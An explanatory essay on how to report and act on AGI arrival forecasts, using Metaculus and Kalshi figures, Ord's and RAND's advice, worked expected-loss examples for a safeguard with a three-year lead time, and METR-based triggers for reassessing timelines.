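As of 30 October 2025, the median forecast from about 1,800 forecasters on Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in June 2033. To qualify, one system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car, and reach set scores on knowledge and coding tests. The 50% interval ran from 13 October 2028 to June 2045, so the forecast implied a one-in-four chance of arrival within about three years.

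A one-sentence summary can give two dated probabilities, such as "25% by October 2028 and 50% by June 2033". If the reader's deadline falls between the published dates, the writer has to estimate the probability and should say so. For arrival before 2031, the log-normal curve fitted to this forecast gives 39% and a straight line between the published dates gives 37%, so "a little under 40%" is a fair estimate.

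The date of the reading is the easiest detail to include. Metaculus's median had been October 2033 only 17 days earlier, and in February it had been April 2030.

The philosopher Toby Ord explains in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* why quoting a single year misleads people. Academics may mean a median, but most people think they can complain if the year passes without the event. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 of when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its median was four years away, which almost everyone would understand as three to five years, but its 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord also divides the forecast by US presidential term, which suits a reader in government. The chance of arrival was 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. A government that planned only for the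 most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

### Rewriting a headline

In February 2026, PredictStreet ran an article headlined in part "Why Kalshi Traders Are Betting Big on OpenAI Achieving AGI Before 2030". "Betting big" suggests that traders expected it to happen. In fact the price was 42 cents, so they thought it more likely that it would not. A more complete version would be:

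In early February 2026, Kalshi traders gave a 14% chance that OpenAI would announce before 2027 that it had reached AGI, and a 42% chance that it would do so before 2030. These prices put the median date for the announcement after 2029, but they don't show how long after.

The new version names the event, an announcement, that the contract pays on. It has no 50% interval because the last price is below 50%, so the upper end is unknown.

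PredictStreet gave the 42% in its opening paragraph and took it to mean that "nearly half of the informed betting public" expected AGI within four years. That doesn't follow, because a contract can also trade at 42 cents when every trader puts the chance at 42% and none of them expects AGI in that time.

The article also argued that traders could not easily manipulate the price, and cited weekly volume of nearly $6 billion across all major platforms. Most of that volume was in contracts unrelated to AI, and AGI contracts often have very little money staked on them. Anyone quoting an exchange price should therefore also give the contract's open interest, if the exchange publishes it.

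### A decision with a three-year lead time

Suppose that on 30 October 2025 an organisation is deciding when to start building a safeguard against the misuse of human-level AI. Building it takes three years. A planner who looks only at the median forecast sees more than seven and a half years before general AI arrives, and concludes that work can wait until June 2030.

Starting work on the safeguard now costs 1 unit more than starting in 2030, because the organisation spends the money earlier and some of the work may be outdated by the time anyone needs it. If general AI arrives before the safeguard is ready, the organisation loses 10 units.

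Multiplying the 25% chance of arrival within three years by the loss of 10 gives an expected loss of 2.5. Comparing that with a cost of 1 is correct for a stopgap that works immediately and lasts three years, such as extra staff to watch for misuse. A stopgap like this is worth buying if the chance of arrival is above 1 ÷ 10, or 10%.

For the safeguard, the calculation counts the wrong cases. Even if work starts immediately, the safeguard won't be ready until 30 October 2028, about two weeks after the date by which the forecast gives a 25% chance of arrival. If general AI arrives before then, the organisation is unprepared whatever it decides now. An early start helps only if general AI arrives between the two possible completion dates, October 2028 and June 2033:

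net gain = loss × (chance of arrival by the later completion date − chance by the earlier one) − extra cost

This gives 10 × (50% − 25%) − 1 = 1.5, so starting now is still worth it. The avoided loss is 2.5 in both calculations only because the forecast puts 25% of the probability in each period.

The 25% could easily be wrong. Ord gives transformative AI only about a 10% chance of arriving within three years. But Todd found that almost everyone had recently underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to test a higher figure, such as 40%. The table shows the expected loss each measure avoids, which can be compared with its cost of 1.

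| Chance of arrival within three years | Immediate stopgap | Safeguard, if the median stays at June 2033 | Safeguard, if the whole curve moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

A higher chance of early arrival makes the stopgap more valuable and, if the median stays fixed, the safeguard less valuable. At a 40% chance, the safeguard only breaks even, because general AI would so often arrive before anyone could finish it.

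The last column moves the whole log-normal curve earlier or later, keeping its spread and the June 2033 finish date for the planner who waits. This is usually more realistic, because someone who changes the probability for the first three years will normally change the median too. In this column, starting now is worth the cost in all three rows.

A one-year delay also loses more than it saves. It would move completion to October 2029, and the curve puts about 7% of the probability on the year before that, for an expected loss of 0.7. If the extra cost of an early start builds up evenly between 2025 and 2030, the delay saves only about 0.2.

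The result is more sensitive to the loss than to the forecast. The safeguard breaks even only at 25% if the loss is 4 instead of 10, or if the loss is 10 but the safeguard prevents only 40% of it.

Later forecasts made waiting look worse. By 6 December 2026 the Metaculus median was 15 April 2030, so a planner who still followed the median could wait about four more months before starting work. A safeguard started that day would be ready in December 2029, and the estimated curve gives about a 47% chance that general AI arrives first, compared with about 34% for a safeguard started in October 2025. By the newer forecast, the 13-month delay raised the expected loss by 1.3 units. The median could instead have moved later, which would have made waiting look better.

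### RAND's advice: scenarios and triggers

In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues advised governments to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would matter enormously. On this view, governments should have a contingency plan for an early arrival of AGI for the same reasons. CFG, a European think tank, also wrote scenarios for policymakers, partly because reports about AI capabilities conflict.

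Sarma and colleagues have good reason to avoid exact figures. They rate any specific date as a weak signal because nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. They also point out that officials can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether a policy would change that chance. They would rather ask forecasters conditional questions, such as how the date would change under a different investment policy. In the example above, the useful questions would be how much harm to expect with and without the safeguard.

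They also recommend choosing in advance which observable events, or triggers, should prompt planners to reassess. The type of trigger depends on the policy. Security measures should respond to what AI systems have been shown to do, and should be planned around the shorter plausible timelines. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses, although governments need years to set up the programmes. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts are.

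The two example triggers for reconsidering a long timeline are AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first trigger was close to being met by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports METR's finding that the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. If that continues, models will reach two-week tasks around March 2027 and four-week tasks around the end of June. The models still did worse than people on work that requires judgement, so planners could disagree about whether a long but easily checked task counts as a "project".

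Measurement is also getting less precise as the trigger approaches. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) discussed an estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks half the time. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few very long tasks. METR has since added longer ones, but in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

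Outsiders can hardly observe the second trigger. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusually good access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They estimated a twofold acceleration, with a wide interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The estimate also measures how much research has sped up, not the share of it that AI has automated, so it doesn't settle whether the trigger has been met.

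Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as trip wires that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, without any dramatic change in policy. They want triggers to make people reassess, but this leaves open what an organisation should do when a trigger is met.

### When to use the probabilities directly

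A scenario can show that the early arrival of human-level AI deserves a plan, but not how much to spend on it. Ord compares people who ignore a credible possibility to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. A mayor who knew only that an eruption was plausible couldn't decide whether to evacuate the town or just repair the roads out of it, because that depends on the probability of an eruption, the cost of each measure and the harm it would prevent.

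Planning with probabilities can also justify slow projects that a scenario of early AGI would rule out. In his Forethought essay, Ord considers writing a book that will take about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within that time. His median is 2038, according to Wiblin, though he doesn't rule out an arrival within nine months. If transformative AI would make the book worthless, a 20% chance of it still leaves the book with 80% of its expected value. Someone who put the chance at 60% would keep only 40% of that value, and might reasonably choose a quicker project.

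People can often make a decision without knowing the exact probability, because the decision depends only on whether the probability is above some threshold. The stopgap is worth buying at any probability above 10%, so two people who estimate 20% and 40% can agree to buy it. They would need to settle their disagreement only if the threshold fell between their estimates.

The threshold is harder to defend if the loss is a guess. Sarma and colleagues warn that planners can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. In the example, raising the loss from 10 to 1,000 lowers the stopgap's threshold from 10% to 0.1%, and almost nobody's forecast is below that. The costs of acting too early are also easy to underestimate, because nobody can count the research projects that a premature rule discouraged. If the costs and losses are this uncertain, comparing a few scenarios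 is more honest than calculating a precise threshold.

Probabilities are most useful for decisions with roughly known costs and a long lead time, such as whether to fund a research programme or build a safeguard. The forecast also has to be about the event that matters for the decision. Metaculus's question on general AI requires a system that can assemble a model car, but a safeguard against AI-assisted cyberattacks may be needed well before then, so the forecast date would be too late a deadline for building it.

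Triggers suit measures that an organisation can put in place quickly, such as restricting access to a model, because it can wait for evidence and still act in time. They are a poor way to decide when to start measures that take a long time. If AI completes its first two-week software projects in March 2027 and the organisation only then begins its three-year safeguard, it will finish around March 2030. The December 2026 forecast gives about an even chance that general AI will arrive before then.
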